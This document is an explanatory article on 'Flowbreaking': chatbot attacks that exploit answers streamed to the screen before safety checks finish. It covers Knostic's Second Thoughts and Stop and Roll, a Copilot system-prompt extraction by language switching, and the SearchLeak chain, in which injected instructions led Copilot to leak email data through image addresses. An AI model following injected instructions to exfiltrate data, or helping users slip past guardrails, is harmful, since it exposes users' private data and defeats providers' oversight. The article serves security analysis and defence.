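# Flowbreaking: attacks on AI chatbots that show an answer before it has been checked

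## How a chatbot's answer is streamed and checked

Flowbreaking is an attack on AI chatbots that exploits the order in which the parts of a product run. The attacker keeps an answer that the product's makers wanted to withhold, because the text reached the screen before a safety check finished, or because the check never finished. The security company Knostic coined the name in November 2024, when it described two such attacks, on ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

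A large language model only produces text. People use it through an LLM application, a product built around the model with an interface, server code, filters and often a store of documents to draw on. Developers train models to refuse some requests, but the training is not reliable, so many products also have guardrails, which are components outside the model that check prompts or answers against a policy and can block them. Checking an answer takes time, and people using a chatbot don't like to wait.

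### From prompt to screen

Azure OpenAI is the service through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. When someone sends a prompt to a company's chatbot built on this service, the prompt first goes through classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering* page, as of October 2024, the main classifiers look for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate what they find on a four-level scale from safe to high. By default, the service blocks anything rated medium or above. If it blocks the prompt, the company's software gets an error and the user gets no answer.

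A chatbot's model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a word or part of one, and each depends on the tokens before it, so a long answer takes a while. The server can send the whole answer once it is finished, or it can stream the answer, sending it piece by piece while the model is still writing. OpenAI's programming interface sends the whole answer at once by default, and developers can turn on streaming with one setting. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a short joke about scientists and atoms is sent in twelve pieces, ten of them single words and the other two punctuation. The user's browser adds each piece to the page as it arrives.

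The classifiers also have to check the answer, because a harmless-looking question can produce text that breaks the policy. This check can run between the server and the browser, so that no text reaches the user unchecked, or it can run while the answer is being delivered.

Products stream answers so that users can start reading before the whole answer is written. At 50 tokens a second (an illustrative speed, as real speeds vary a lot) and four characters to a token, a 600-word answer takes about 18 seconds to write. Without streaming, the user would look at a blank space for all of that time. Streaming lets the user start reading almost at once, and the model writes faster than most people read. The user can also see early on that an answer has gone wrong and press Stop.

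A company can't get text back once it has left the server, because the text is then in the memory of the user's machine. The application can still make its own page replace the answer with a refusal or an error message. This is retraction, and it changes only what the page shows. Someone who has taken a screenshot, copied the text or run a program that logs incoming data still has the answer.

### Check first or send first

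A race condition is a flaw in which the result depends on which of two concurrent processes finishes first. For example, a cinema's booking site might have one seat left. Ann's request checks the seat and finds it free. Before the site records her booking, Ben's request also finds the seat free, and the site sells it twice. If Ben had clicked a few milliseconds later, the site would have shown him that the seat was taken. Each step works correctly by itself, and the usual repair is to make Ben's request wait until the site has finished with Ann's.

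In a streamed chatbot, the two processes are delivering the answer and checking it. Unless the developer chooses otherwise, Azure OpenAI holds back (buffers) each section of the answer, runs the classifiers on it, and then either releases it or returns an error without the offending text. The user sees only text that has passed the filter, but it arrives in buffer-sized chunks instead of word by word.

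The other option, which Microsoft calls the Asynchronous Filter, sends each token immediately and runs the classifiers in the background, so the text streams smoothly with no delay from the filter. If the classifiers find a violation, the service sends a signal and stops the stream, but Microsoft guarantees only that the signal will come within about 1,000 characters of the offending text.

The exposure window is the interval between the delivery of forbidden content and the guardrail's decision on it, and it can be measured in text as well as time. At six characters per word, including the space, 1,000 characters is about 165 words, a longish paragraph, and takes five seconds to arrive at the illustrative speed above. A model twice as fast would halve that time, but the user would still receive all 165 words.

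It's a bit of a stretch to call this option a race condition, because race conditions are normally unintended and a developer who turns on the Asynchronous Filter has accepted that text will often reach the user before it has been checked. Microsoft's *Content streaming*, a later version of the documentation, includes a troubleshooting entry on forbidden text that appears briefly before the filter flags it, and explains that the filter is "working as designed".

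Amazon offers the same choice in Bedrock, its service for building on other companies' models as well as its own. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the default synchronous mode buffers and scans each chunk of the answer before the user gets it. The asynchronous mode sends chunks as soon as they are generated and blocks later ones if the scan finds a problem. Amazon gives no figure comparable to Microsoft's 1,000 characters. It warns that the asynchronous mode can't mask sensitive information but doesn't explain why. Presumably, it's because masking means replacing, say, a phone number with a placeholder, and the server can do that only to text it hasn't sent yet.

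Neither order helps much if the check never finishes. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, when the filtering system is down or can't finish in time, the request goes through unfiltered. The response includes an error message to that effect, and Microsoft advises developers to look for it. An application that doesn't look for the message will treat an unchecked answer like a checked one. Microsoft could have chosen to return nothing in such cases, but then a chatbot would stop answering whenever its filter failed.

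Zarfati (2023), in *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service*, introduced the asynchronous filter on 15 November 2023, a year before Knostic's disclosure, and warned that users might receive harmful passages that the ordinary filter would have caught at once. For that reason, Microsoft at first limited the feature to customers who applied and were approved.

The restriction was later lifted, though it is hard to say exactly when. In the May 2024 entry of *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service*, Microsoft announced that the feature was open to all Azure OpenAI customers, but that October its content-filtering page still listed the feature as a preview for approved customers only. Later documentation describes it as a finished feature open to everyone. There Microsoft recommends the buffered default for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries.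 It suggests the asynchronous filter for uses such as internal development tools and creative writing assistants, provided the developer can remove text already on the screen.

### A request for song lyrics

Microsoft's documentation includes a sample of the messages a server sends when the asynchronous filter stops an answer. The user asks for the lyrics to "Hey Jude". The server first sends the result of the prompt check, which found nothing wrong in any of the four harm categories. It then sends each token in its own message, without a safety rating.

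The server sends an annotation only after these messages. The annotation contains no new text and gives the filter's findings on text already sent. It covers characters 65 to 1056 and rates them safe for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The next message covers the same range, records a match with protected material, and ends the stream with a filter signal.

Microsoft counts these positions from the start of the prompt, so the first 65 characters are probably the prompt and its formatting. That leaves 991 characters of answer, just inside the promised limit. Microsoft describes the positions as coarse, so this count is approximate. But annotations refer only to tokens that have already been sent, so the user had received about 165 words of the song by the time the filter flagged it. Nothing in the rest of the stream removes those words, and a developer who wants them off the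 screen has to write the code to do it.

The filter for protected text, as Zarfati describes it, looks for sequences of tokens that also occur in an index of third-party works. Part of the delay arises because a song's title and first few words break no rule, so the filter can't find a violation until enough of the text has accumulated. A buffered filter also has to wait for enough text, but it can hold the lines back in the meantime.

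Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft covers customers against certain copyright claims, but it cautions that the commitment may not extend to text that the filter flags retroactively.

A companion sample, in which the user asks what color is, passes every check. But the message that marks the end of the model's answer goes out before the filter's last annotation, so the reader has the complete answer while the check is still running. This makes no difference in the sample because the answer is harmless.

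### What other vendors tell developers

OpenAI warns that streaming makes moderation harder because a partial answer may be more difficult to evaluate than a whole one. Developers can request moderation scores along with a generated answer, but when they stream, the scores come only after the full output is available. OpenAI's moderation guide tells developers to review the results before showing the output to a user. A developer who relies on these scores therefore has to either hold back the whole answer, which gives up the benefit of streaming, or show it unreviewed.

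The moderation step can also fail, in which case the developer gets an error instead of the scores. OpenAI's sample code takes the cautious option and stops the program when that happens. Azure's filter does the opposite when it can't run in time.

Anthropic runs its classifiers while an answer is streaming. Starting with the Claude 4 models, a stream ends with a "refusal" marker when a classifier stops it, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. The sample response there includes some text from before the interruption, so part of an answer can evidently get out first, though Anthropic doesn't say how much. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that was refused before continuing the conversation, because Claude will otherwise keep refusing. This fixes the conversation history sent to the model, but the partial answer stays on the user's screen unless the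 developer clears it.

The refusal also comes as an ordinary successful response, and Anthropic points out that a developer who monitors only error rates will miss it.

Google's Gemini models have filters that empty the content field of a blocked response, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, although most of the adjustable filters are off by default on newer models. Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* adds that the field is also empty in streamed responses when a filter blocks the output. But an empty field in a late piece doesn't remove the earlier pieces, so the application has to handle those. According to a contributor to *'finish_reason': 'SAFETY'*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the Gemini chat app may erase the entire response up to that point and tell the user that it can't answer. That would be a retraction as defined above, though a forum post is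 weak evidence of how the app works.

Google also sells a separate guardrail service, Model Armor, which began checking streamed text in preview in May 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*. A developer can have the service collect all the chunks and check them together, or check each one as it arrives, according to Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses*. The mode determines when the result arrives, but the developer still decides whether to hold back the text until then.

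Developers may choose not to wait for the check because waiting slows the display. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a toolkit that programmers use to build LLM applications, addresses the complaint that Azure's streams are slow and come in big chunks, which is the visible effect of buffering. Users have reported that switching the output filter from the default to the asynchronous setting fixes this. A developer who makes the switch also changes which text goes out unchecked, perhaps without thinking of it as a decision about safety.

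These options are for developers who build their own products on the vendors' models, and they don't establish how ChatGPT or Microsoft 365 Copilot handled answers in 2024. In Microsoft's *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users*, Sarah Bird, who led work on responsible AI at the company, said Microsoft's filtering technology was essential to releasing several products responsibly, including Microsoft 365 Copilot. No one in the article mentions a streaming mode. Outsiders had to infer the order of events from what appeared on the screen and what then disappeared.

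## Second Thoughts and Stop and Roll, as Knostic reported them in 2024

On 26 November 2024, Knostic published a blog post and a press release about chatbots that show an answer before it has been checked. According to Ynetnews' *Israeli researchers discover method to hack AI*, Gadi Evron, its chief executive, and Sounil Yu, a former chief security scientist at Bank of America, founded the company in 2023. It had 14 employees and $3.3 million in funding.

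Knostic sells access controls for language models, meant to keep workplace chatbots from telling employees things they don't need to know for their jobs. It therefore benefits when customers worry about chatbots that reveal too much. In the blog post *LLM Flowbreaking*, Evron discloses this interest and adds that the research began as the CEO's side project. Knostic also hoped to sell protection for one of the two products it tested. SiliconANGLE's *Knostic raises $11M to strengthen enterprise AI security with need-to-know access controls* (2025) describes the company's controls as a safety layer for tools such as Microsoft 365 Copilot.

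### Second Thoughts

Second Thoughts starts with a question on a topic that the product should avoid. In Evron's account, the components then act in this order:

1. The first-line guardrails, which should stop a forbidden answer from starting, let the question through.
2. The model begins to answer, and the server streams the text to the user's browser.
3. A second-line guardrail, which watches the answer as the model writes it, flags the text.
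4. The server tells the browser to retract the answer.
5. The browser erases the text and shows an error message or a milder answer in its place.

The user sees a few lines appear and then vanish. At the illustrative speed of 50 tokens a second, four lines of 15 words take just under two seconds to arrive, so the user may not have time to read them all. But Chrome's built-in developer tools list everything a page receives from the server, and one of Knostic's screenshots shows a deleted ChatGPT answer still in that list.

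Evron gives three examples. In the first, which the AI professional Sarah Freye noticed and recorded, Microsoft 365 Copilot explains an offensive word and then replaces the explanation. In the second, the tester asks Copilot about a sensitive term over several turns, ruling out its innocent meanings one by one, until Copilot begins explaining the forbidden meaning and then retracts what it wrote. In the third, Knostic asks ChatGPT what kinds of request would lead to a retraction, and ChatGPT begins a list of suggestions and then retracts it.

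Knostic could observe only the browser's part of this sequence, so Evron calls the architecture a "best guess". He names three mechanisms that might deliver the command to erase the answer, but doesn't choose between them. The guess is reasonable because it matches Azure's asynchronous filtering.

Evron thinks the designers accepted the risk for the sake of speed. The check might then fall behind because the guardrail does badly on very short pieces of text, its threshold for flagging is too high, or it has more traffic than it can handle. Knostic could not tell which of these applied.

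### Stop and Roll

In Stop and Roll, the user asks a forbidden question, waits for part of the answer to appear, and presses Stop before the guardrail flags it. According to Evron, this stops both the model's output and the guardrail's check. The browser never receives a command to erase the partial answer, so it stays on the page.

In Second Thoughts, the check finishes too late, so the user has to save the text before it disappears or recover it from the browser's records. The check never finishes in Stop and Roll, so the user can just read the answer.

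Knostic demonstrated Stop and Roll on ChatGPT with a request much like the one in its third example. In a video, the answer stays on the page when the tester presses Stop, but ChatGPT retracts it when the tester doesn't. This comparison is better evidence than a single recording because it makes it less likely that the guardrail missed the answer. More runs would make the evidence stronger, since chatbots vary their answers from one run to the next and a guardrail might flag one version and pass another.

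Even if pressing Stop reliably prevents the retraction, it may not end the check. The server may have finished the check after the browser closed the connection, so the browser never received the instruction to erase the answer. The user would see the same thing in both cases. Reloading the conversation later to see whether the answer was still there could have helped tell them apart, but Evron doesn't mention trying this.

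Whether Stop also ended the check matters more to OpenAI than to the user, because OpenAI might never find out that the answer had broken its policy if the check didn't finish. If it did finish, OpenAI could still act on the violation later.

Stop and Roll adds little to Second Thoughts for someone who knows how to use the browser's developer tools. The browser has already received the text in both cases, and pressing Stop early means getting less of it. Most people don't know about such tools, and Stop and Roll mainly helps them.

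### The definition and the four windows

Evron proposes Flowbreaking as a third kind of attack on LLM applications, after jailbreaking and prompt injection. He takes his definitions of the other two from Simon Willison, the programmer who introduced the term "prompt injection". A jailbreak gets around the safety filters built into the model. Prompt injection exploits the way an application combines its developer's instructions with untrusted text. For example, an email assistant might obey a command a stranger has hidden in a message.

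Evron defines Flowbreaking as an attack on the application's implementation and architecture. The attacker puts a component, such as a second-line guardrail, out of sync with the data it should check, "otherwise" exploits the component, or manipulates how components interact. The word "otherwise" makes the definition so broad that it could cover almost any software bug in a product that contains a language model.

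The categories also overlap in practice. Evron describes the prompt for Second Thoughts as similar to a jailbreak, because it has to get past the first-line guardrails before there is any answer to retract. He adds the element of timing, comparing Flowbreaking to a race condition. Three days later, the security writer Bruce Schneier took up the comparison in *Race Condition Attacks against LLMs* (2024). It suits Stop and Roll better than Second Thoughts, because the outcome of Stop and Roll seems to depend on whether the user's click or the guardrail's decision comes first.

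Evron lists four windows of opportunity for an attacker. He calls the list theoretical and doesn't say which window each of his attacks uses, so the last column of this table is an interpretation.

| Window | What goes wrong | Did Knostic's tests demonstrate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Short or early content | The user has all of the forbidden part before the guardrail can judge it | Partly, in the Copilot example that explains a word |
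| Slow check | The guardrail's decision takes effect after the text has reached the user | Yes, in Second Thoughts |
| Overwhelmed or exploited component | An attacker floods a component or takes control of it, which affects the others | No |
| Steps out of order | The application skips a check or runs it at the wrong time | Yes, in Stop and Roll, if Stop really ends the check |

The first two windows are hard to separate. A forbidden yes or no fits in one token, which at the illustrative speed arrives in a fiftieth of a second, too fast for almost any guardrail running in the background. The explanation of a word also tends to come in the first sentence or two of an answer. Knostic didn't compare short answers with long ones, or early content with late, so we can't tell from its tests how much a short answer or early placement helps an attacker.

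Evron points to work on attacks that go further than Knostic's own. He cites a talk by Michael Bargury and Inbar Raz at the 2024 Black Hat security conference, which involved code execution, and academic research on a buffer overflow and on the disclosure of another user's prompt. The academic research is almost certainly a pair of Google DeepMind papers, because the descriptions match and Evron thanks Itay Yona, who worked on both papers.

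Both papers concern models that send each token to a few specialised parts, called experts. When a server batches several users' requests, the requests can compete for room in the same expert. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) showed in a toy experiment that a malicious request could change the output for other people's harmless ones. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses this competition to guess a victim's text token by token. The attack recovered 996 of 1,000 secret messages, each a single common English word. The attacker had full access to the model and could arrange the batch.

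These are serious studies, but they give Evron's case little support. They exploit a flaw in how the model itself processes a batch, while Flowbreaking, as he defines it, concerns the whole application, mostly the components around the model. They do share with Flowbreaking the idea that efficient designs let one process interfere with another.

### How much Knostic documented

The evidence for both attacks consists of a handful of screenshots and videos. Evron doesn't report how many times Knostic tried each prompt, how often it worked, or how long the text stayed on the screen. The recordings show that the behaviour occurred, but a company can't use them to estimate how often its employees would encounter it.

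The tests would also be hard to repeat. Evron warns that the prompts stopped working hours to weeks after their first use, and that the researchers had to keep revising them or writing new ones. He doesn't explain why, but the vendors may have updated their filters, or the prompts may have been unreliable from the start. Yet he describes the ChatGPT prompt as "consistently reproducible", and it isn't clear how that fits with his warning.

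The post is inconsistent about the model used in its ChatGPT example of Second Thoughts, which is labelled as a test on o1-mini but described as 4o-mini in the paragraph underneath. Perhaps Knostic tried both. The difference may not matter much, since the guardrail is outside the model, but anyone repeating the test would need to know which model was used. Knostic's press release, *New LLM attack class, Flowbreaking, successfully caused a widely used LLM* (2024), describes both attacks as "reproduced on ChatGPT and Microsoft O365 Copilot", but in the blog post Evron demonstrates Stop and Roll only on ChatGPT.

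The post's most alarming claim is the least supported. The post was originally headlined "Suicide Bot", a title still found in an index entry, Thinkst's *Suicide Bot* (2024). In the opening, Evron writes that a widely used model can "potentially" instruct a girl on self-harm. He doesn't name the product and withholds the example, because of its content and because Knostic wanted to inform the provider first. But in the summary at the end of the post, he names ChatGPT and omits "potentially".

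According to the press release, a researcher posed as the girl, and Knostic made the discovery after publishing its other results. Knostic promised further details once it had told the provider. No follow-up has turned up in English or Hebrew.

Withholding the example was defensible, but readers can't judge the claim without it. They can't tell how specific the instructions were. They also can't tell whether ChatGPT retracted them, or would have if the researcher hadn't pressed Stop. If no guardrail ever flagged the answer, ChatGPT simply failed to refuse, which is still a problem but has nothing to do with timing.

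Retraction is much better documented, because other people had already seen it. According to Windows Report's *Another Copilot bug reported, it retracts responses to inappropriate questions* (February 2024), the Copilot built into Windows 11 answered an inappropriate question and took the answer back within seconds. It refused right away on some other sensitive subjects. This fits the idea of two lines of guardrails and suggests that the first may be more likely to catch worse material. The mild examples in Knostic's post may therefore not be a good guide to what happens with such material.

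404 Media's *Microsoft’s AI Will Delete Its Own Answers Before Your Eyes* describes a similar case. A Reddit user asked Copilot about a slang word for buttocks. Copilot began explaining it, stopped mid-sentence, deleted everything and suggested a different topic. Willison (2024), in *LLM Flowbreaking*, recalls watching Anthropic's Claude 2 delete a podcast transcript in 2023. Claude had almost finished tidying it up when it reached a part where the hosts talked about bomb threats. Willison has also saved retracted text by quickly copying and pasting it.

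None of these people were attempting an attack, which makes Second Thoughts easy to believe. Knostic therefore contributed less by discovering retraction than by showing that the retracted text remained in the network record. There seem to be no independent reports of Stop and Roll, so the evidence for it is Knostic's video.

### Salaries, trade secrets and a system prompt

Some of the press coverage claimed much more than the blog post did. Ynetnews reported that the researchers had extracted salaries, private communications and trade secrets, and The Jerusalem Post's *Less secure than we thought* gives nearly the same list. Knostic's press release referred generally to "sensitive data" and "protected information". The blog post has no example of either attack revealing anything from a company's files, and its Copilot examples are about the meanings of words.

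It isn't obvious how Second Thoughts would reveal a boss's salary. Knostic's *How We Discovered an Attack in Copilot's File Permissions* explains that Microsoft limits Copilot to documents that the user has permission to open. So the salary would normally have to be in a file that the employee could already read directly, perhaps because someone in the personnel department had shared it too widely. A guardrail would also have to recognise the salary as forbidden, but only after Copilot had shown it. The main filters that Microsoft describes for Azure look for things like hate and violence, not salaries.

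The other big claim is that Knostic extracted Microsoft 365 Copilot's system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model before the conversation starts. SiliconANGLE's *Knostic research unveils timing-based vulnerabilities in AI large language models* (2024) credits Knostic with doing this by "this method", meaning the retraction attack. The article calls the vulnerabilities "#noRAGrets" instead of Flowbreaking.

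Knostic's own account differs. In *Exposing Microsoft Copilot's Hidden System Prompt*, Goldberg explains that the researchers switched between languages until Copilot produced, in Latin, what looked like its instructions. This was a jailbreak, and it didn't depend on getting text out before a guardrail could act. Second Thoughts occurred only afterwards, when the researchers asked Copilot to translate the Latin into English and it started to, then erased the translation. Goldberg took this as a strong sign that the text was sensitive, and therefore real.

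A retraction is weak evidence that the instructions are real. It suggests that a guardrail flagged the text, but a guardrail that looks for leaked instructions might just as readily flag ones the model had made up. Goldberg also checked that Copilot behaved as the text prescribed, for instance by referring questions about privacy to Microsoft's privacy policy, but Copilot might well do that anyway. Goldberg concedes that the text may contain hallucinations or be one part of a longer prompt. It's also uncertain which Copilot the text came from. It describes "an AI companion created by Microsoft", which sounds more like the consumer chatbot than the workplace product in SiliconANGLE's report.

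Smaller errors include the names Globes (2024) gives the two attacks, "the second computer" and "Stop and Flow". The first is probably a translation error, since the Hebrew words for "thought" and "computer" are nearly the same.

SiliconANGLE, Ynetnews and Globes quote neither OpenAI nor Microsoft, Evron doesn't mention a response from either company, and no public reply to the disclosure has turned up. Microsoft did fix a different flaw that Knostic found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. When an employee lost access to a file, Copilot took some time to register the change, probably because of a delay in syncing permissions, Knostic thinks. Until then, it would still reveal the file's contents. This flaw leaked restricted company data because of bad timing, which is much closer to what the newspapers had described, but it didn't depend on streaming or retraction.

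## SearchLeak in 2026, and whether these flaws form a new class

On 15 June 2026, the security company Varonis published *SearchLeak*, which describes an attack that got private data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot by exploiting the order of events in a streamed answer. The attack chained three weaknesses in Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches an organisation's emails, calendars and files. One of the weaknesses was a clean-up step that ran too late.

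### How the image request got out first

When an answer contains an image, the browser contacts the server named in the image's address without waiting for a click, and anything else written into that address goes to the server too. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* describes how an attacker could plant text on a web page to steal data this way through an earlier Microsoft chatbot.

Microsoft knew that Copilot's answers might contain dangerous markup. It had a clean-up step that wrapped the answer so that the browser would show any markup as plain text, but this step ran only after Copilot had finished writing. In Varonis's account, the attack went like this:

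1. The victim clicks a link to a real Microsoft address, which opens Copilot's search page and supplies a query.
2. Copilot treats the query as instructions, searches the victim's mailbox and starts an answer containing an image. The image's address includes something Copilot found.
3. The browser displays the answer as it streams and requests the image.
4. Copilot finishes the answer, and the clean-up step turns the image into harmless text.

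By the fourth step, the data has already left.

The chain also needed two other weaknesses. First, Copilot followed any instructions the link put in the search box, which Varonis calls parameter-to-prompt injection. Second, the search page let the browser load images only from listed sites, which included Bing but not the attacker's server. One of Bing's image-search features fetches pictures from other addresses on request, so the victim's browser contacted Bing, and Bing's servers sent the data to the attacker. This is server-side request forgery, an old type of flaw in which an attacker gets someone else's server to make a request.

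Varonis calls the late clean-up a "textbook race condition", but the browser had a large advantage. The clean-up couldn't start until the last token, so the browser had a head start unless the image came at the very end. If 100 more tokens followed the image, at an illustrative 50 tokens a second, the head start would be two seconds, and a browser can send a request in milliseconds. A faster clean-up wouldn't have helped. Microsoft had to run it earlier or block one of the other two steps in the attack.

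Varonis says that attackers could have stolen emails, meeting notes and any files that the victim could open through Copilot. In its written walkthrough, the attack steals only the subject line of one email, but this can still do harm because some services put login codes there. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* points out that such codes often stay valid for several minutes.

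### How severe it was

Microsoft published its own record of the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, eleven days before Varonis's post. The record, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates the flaw critical and lists no exploitation. Microsoft had already fixed it on its servers, so customers didn't have to do anything. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation, according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-42824*.

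Varonis's phrase "max severity rating of critical" refers to the highest label in Microsoft's own system, but it is easy to misread as a score of 10 out of 10. On CVSS, the ten-point scale that the industry normally uses, Microsoft gave the flaw 6.5 and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, as The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw* (2026) reported. The Next Web says that both gave it 6.5, but the change history in CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) shows that the database added its own rating on 8 June.

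The two ratings differ only because Microsoft treated the flaw as needing some action by the victim and the database didn't. SearchLeak needs a click, so Microsoft's lower score fits it better. Neither score could have reached 10, because the CVSS formula gives at most 7.5 to a flaw that only exposes data, and only within the vulnerable system.

### Cleaning the text as it is displayed

Varonis recommends cleaning up AI output as it is displayed (at render time). The code that adds each piece of the answer to the page would first neutralise any markup, so the browser would never receive a working image tag.

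Catching an image tag in time should be easier than catching a forbidden answer, because the tag is recognisable wherever it appears, while a guardrail often needs several sentences to judge whether an explanation breaks a policy. A tag can arrive in several pieces, in which case the code has to hold back the unfinished tag until the rest arrives, but it can display the text before it without delay.

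The clean-up also has to cover more than image tags. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes another part of Copilot that removed image tags from a page but left style sheets, which can also make a browser fetch a picture from an outside server. A developer who tries to list every forbidden kind of markup will probably miss one. It's safer to allow only the few kinds an answer needs, such as headings and bold text, and show everything else as plain text.

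Varonis also tells companies to check their lists of trusted sites for any that fetch addresses for other people, as Bing did. That advice turned out to matter on 3 December, when Simonovich (2026) published three more data-theft attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot in *ReLeak*. These attacks required no clicks, because the attacker sends an email containing instructions and Copilot picks them up when the victim asks an ordinary work question.

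*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in one of the three, Copilot again put data in an image address and Bing again sent it out. Microsoft fixed this on 15 November, five months after Varonis's post. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) notes the similarity to SearchLeak. Microsoft's earlier fix evidently hadn't closed every route through Bing. Neither source mentions a late clean-up step, so the image may have got past the clean-up in some other way.

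### Who attacks whom

SearchLeak exploits a flaw similar to the one behind Knostic's two attacks, Second Thoughts and Stop and Roll, but the consequences are very different. In Knostic's attacks, the user is the attacker and gets an answer that the product's makers wanted to withhold. In SearchLeak, the user is the victim, and the harm comes from a copy of the answer being sent to an outsider. The user is allowed to see the answer itself, since it contains their own email.

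The late-permissions flaw that Knostic found in Copilot differs from the others because it gives the user the contents of a company file they are no longer allowed to read. Knostic doesn't say how long the permissions took to update, and it published its demonstration only after Microsoft had fixed the flaw.

| Case | What came too late | Who got the text | Who was harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second Thoughts | The guardrail's decision | The user | Mainly the chatbot's provider |
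| Stop and Roll | The guardrail's decision, if it came at all | The user | Mainly the chatbot's provider |
| SearchLeak | The clean-up of the markup | An outsider | The user and the user's employer |
| Late permissions | The update to the user's permissions | The user | The user's employer |

The harm to the provider in the first two rows is mostly embarrassment, at least in the examples Knostic showed. It would be more serious if the answer helped someone hurt themselves or others.

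### Is it a third class?

Evron proposes Flowbreaking as a third class of attack but acknowledges that the terminology is unsettled. He polled vulnerability researchers, AI testers and system architects, who didn't agree on what to call this kind of problem, and he "went with the majority vote". Knostic's press release is more cautious than the blog post, saying only that the attacks "may constitute" a new class.

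A class of vulnerabilities is most useful when its members share a cause, so that developers can fix them all the same way. In Second Thoughts, Stop and Roll and SearchLeak, text reaches the browser before a check on it has finished, and buffering the text until the check finishes would stop all three attacks.

The late-permissions flaw is a weaker fit for the class. It matches Evron's wording, because Copilot was out of sync with the data it relied on, but buffering the answer wouldn't help if the check used the same outdated permissions. Knostic doesn't call the flaw Flowbreaking in its account, though the page is undated and the company may have written it before coining the name.

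Sharing a cause doesn't make the three cases new. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, already lists race conditions and steps that happen in the wrong order in its catalogue of software weaknesses. Varonis says timing-based ways around clean-up code are well documented. A reader who commented on Schneier's post had found that interrupting the flow of data broke the paywall on some websites, which is much like Stop and Roll without a language model.

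Evron's stronger argument is that security audits should examine the system around the model, as well as the model and its prompts. A tester who records only the final answer would count a retracted answer as a success for the guardrail. That tester would also have missed SearchLeak, because the markup was harmless by the time Copilot finished. The name "Flowbreaking" might remind people to test what happens before the answer is final, but it could do that just as well if it referred to a type of race condition instead of a new class of flaw.

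Schneier thinks the weakness is in the code around the model, and that the model itself isn't being exploited. That is true of the late-permissions flaw, where the model only summarised a file that the software had given it, but less true of Knostic's two attacks, where the model has to start an answer it should have refused. In SearchLeak, the model also followed the attacker's instructions. Varonis regards that as the part specific to AI, because it let the attacker reach two familiar web flaws.

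Schneier also expected many more vulnerabilities in this code within a year, and he was right. In June 2025, researchers disclosed EchoLeak, which stole data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking anything. Microsoft patched Reprompt, a one-click attack by Varonis on the consumer version of Copilot, in January 2026, and SearchLeak and ReLeak followed. The prediction was fairly safe, since companies were adding a lot of new code around their models. These four attacks also give little support to treating Flowbreaking as a class, because SearchLeak is the only one in which the published accounts describe a check that ran too late.

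Willison doubts that the class is new. He hasn't classified SearchLeak, but his *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025) treats EchoLeak as an extended version of a familiar kind of prompt injection. Such an attack needs a system that can access private data, is exposed to an attacker's instructions and can send data out, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". SearchLeak involves all three, and in his scheme the late clean-up would just be part of how the data gets out. Microsoft's record similarly classifies the whole chain as command injection, so someone searching vulnerability records for race conditions would miss it.

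The main catalogues of AI risks don't seem to have adopted the term "flowbreaking". SC Media names all ten categories in the 2026 list for LLM applications from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, and flowbreaking isn't one of them. The term also doesn't appear to be used in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, or in guidance from NIST, the US standards agency.

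The nearest OWASP category is improper output handling, which Auth0's *Trusting AI Output?* defines as passing a model's output to another component without properly validating or cleaning it. SearchLeak fits this definition well, since the other component is the browser. Knostic's attacks fit less well because the text goes to a person. If a new term is needed, it is for attacks like Knostic's, though these also had the smallest demonstrated harm.

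### What retraction can still do

Willison's objection to Flowbreaking also applies to retraction. He argues that anyone who displays text should expect people to find ways to keep it, and he suspects that retraction is closer to "safety theatre" than to a serious safeguard.

He is right about retraction when it is used against someone who wants the text. In his own case, Claude 2 deleted a podcast transcript, and the retraction was worse than useless. He had probably supplied the transcript himself, so the retraction kept only the cleaned-up version from him.

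However, most people who see a forbidden answer aren't trying to keep it. Someone who asks an innocent question and gets a graphic description may be glad to see it disappear. A person in distress who has read two lines of harmful advice can't reread them or follow the rest, unless they know how to recover the text. Removing the answer from the conversation history can also stop the model from building on it in its next reply. Some of the benefit comes from stopping the stream. If a guardrail flags a set of instructions at step three of ten, the user never receives the other seven, even if the first three stay on the screen.

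Neither Knostic nor Willison tested any of this, so it's hard to say how much harm retraction prevents. It's probably worth having as a backup, but a company might count it as a barrier and so let riskier text through.

Willison's objection applies to the text that stays on the screen in Stop and Roll, but not to the interrupted check. If pressing Stop ends the check, the user can switch off a safety control. A guardrail might also warn an administrator or count violations on an account, and neither function depends on whether the user has read the text. Finishing the check on the server after the user presses Stop would preserve those functions.

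In SearchLeak, removing the image after the browser has requested it doesn't protect the victim, and may hide evidence of the attack. Varonis says the response may look odd, but a victim who didn't write the query might well close the page and forget about it.

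## Checking text before it is released, and what that costs

Evron advises companies to deliver an answer only after the model has finished it, but concedes that this is hard on users. Waiting stops both of Knostic's attacks if the application also checks the finished answer before delivering it.

Nearly all of the delay comes from waiting for the model to finish writing, which takes about 18 seconds for a 600-word answer at the illustrative 50 tokens a second. The check itself adds very little. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 36 milliseconds for each call to its guardrail. A 40-token answer takes 0.8 seconds to write, so a product that mostly gives short answers could follow Evron's advice with hardly any delay.

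For longer answers, several research groups have built guardrails that judge the text while the model is still writing it.

### Judging an unfinished answer

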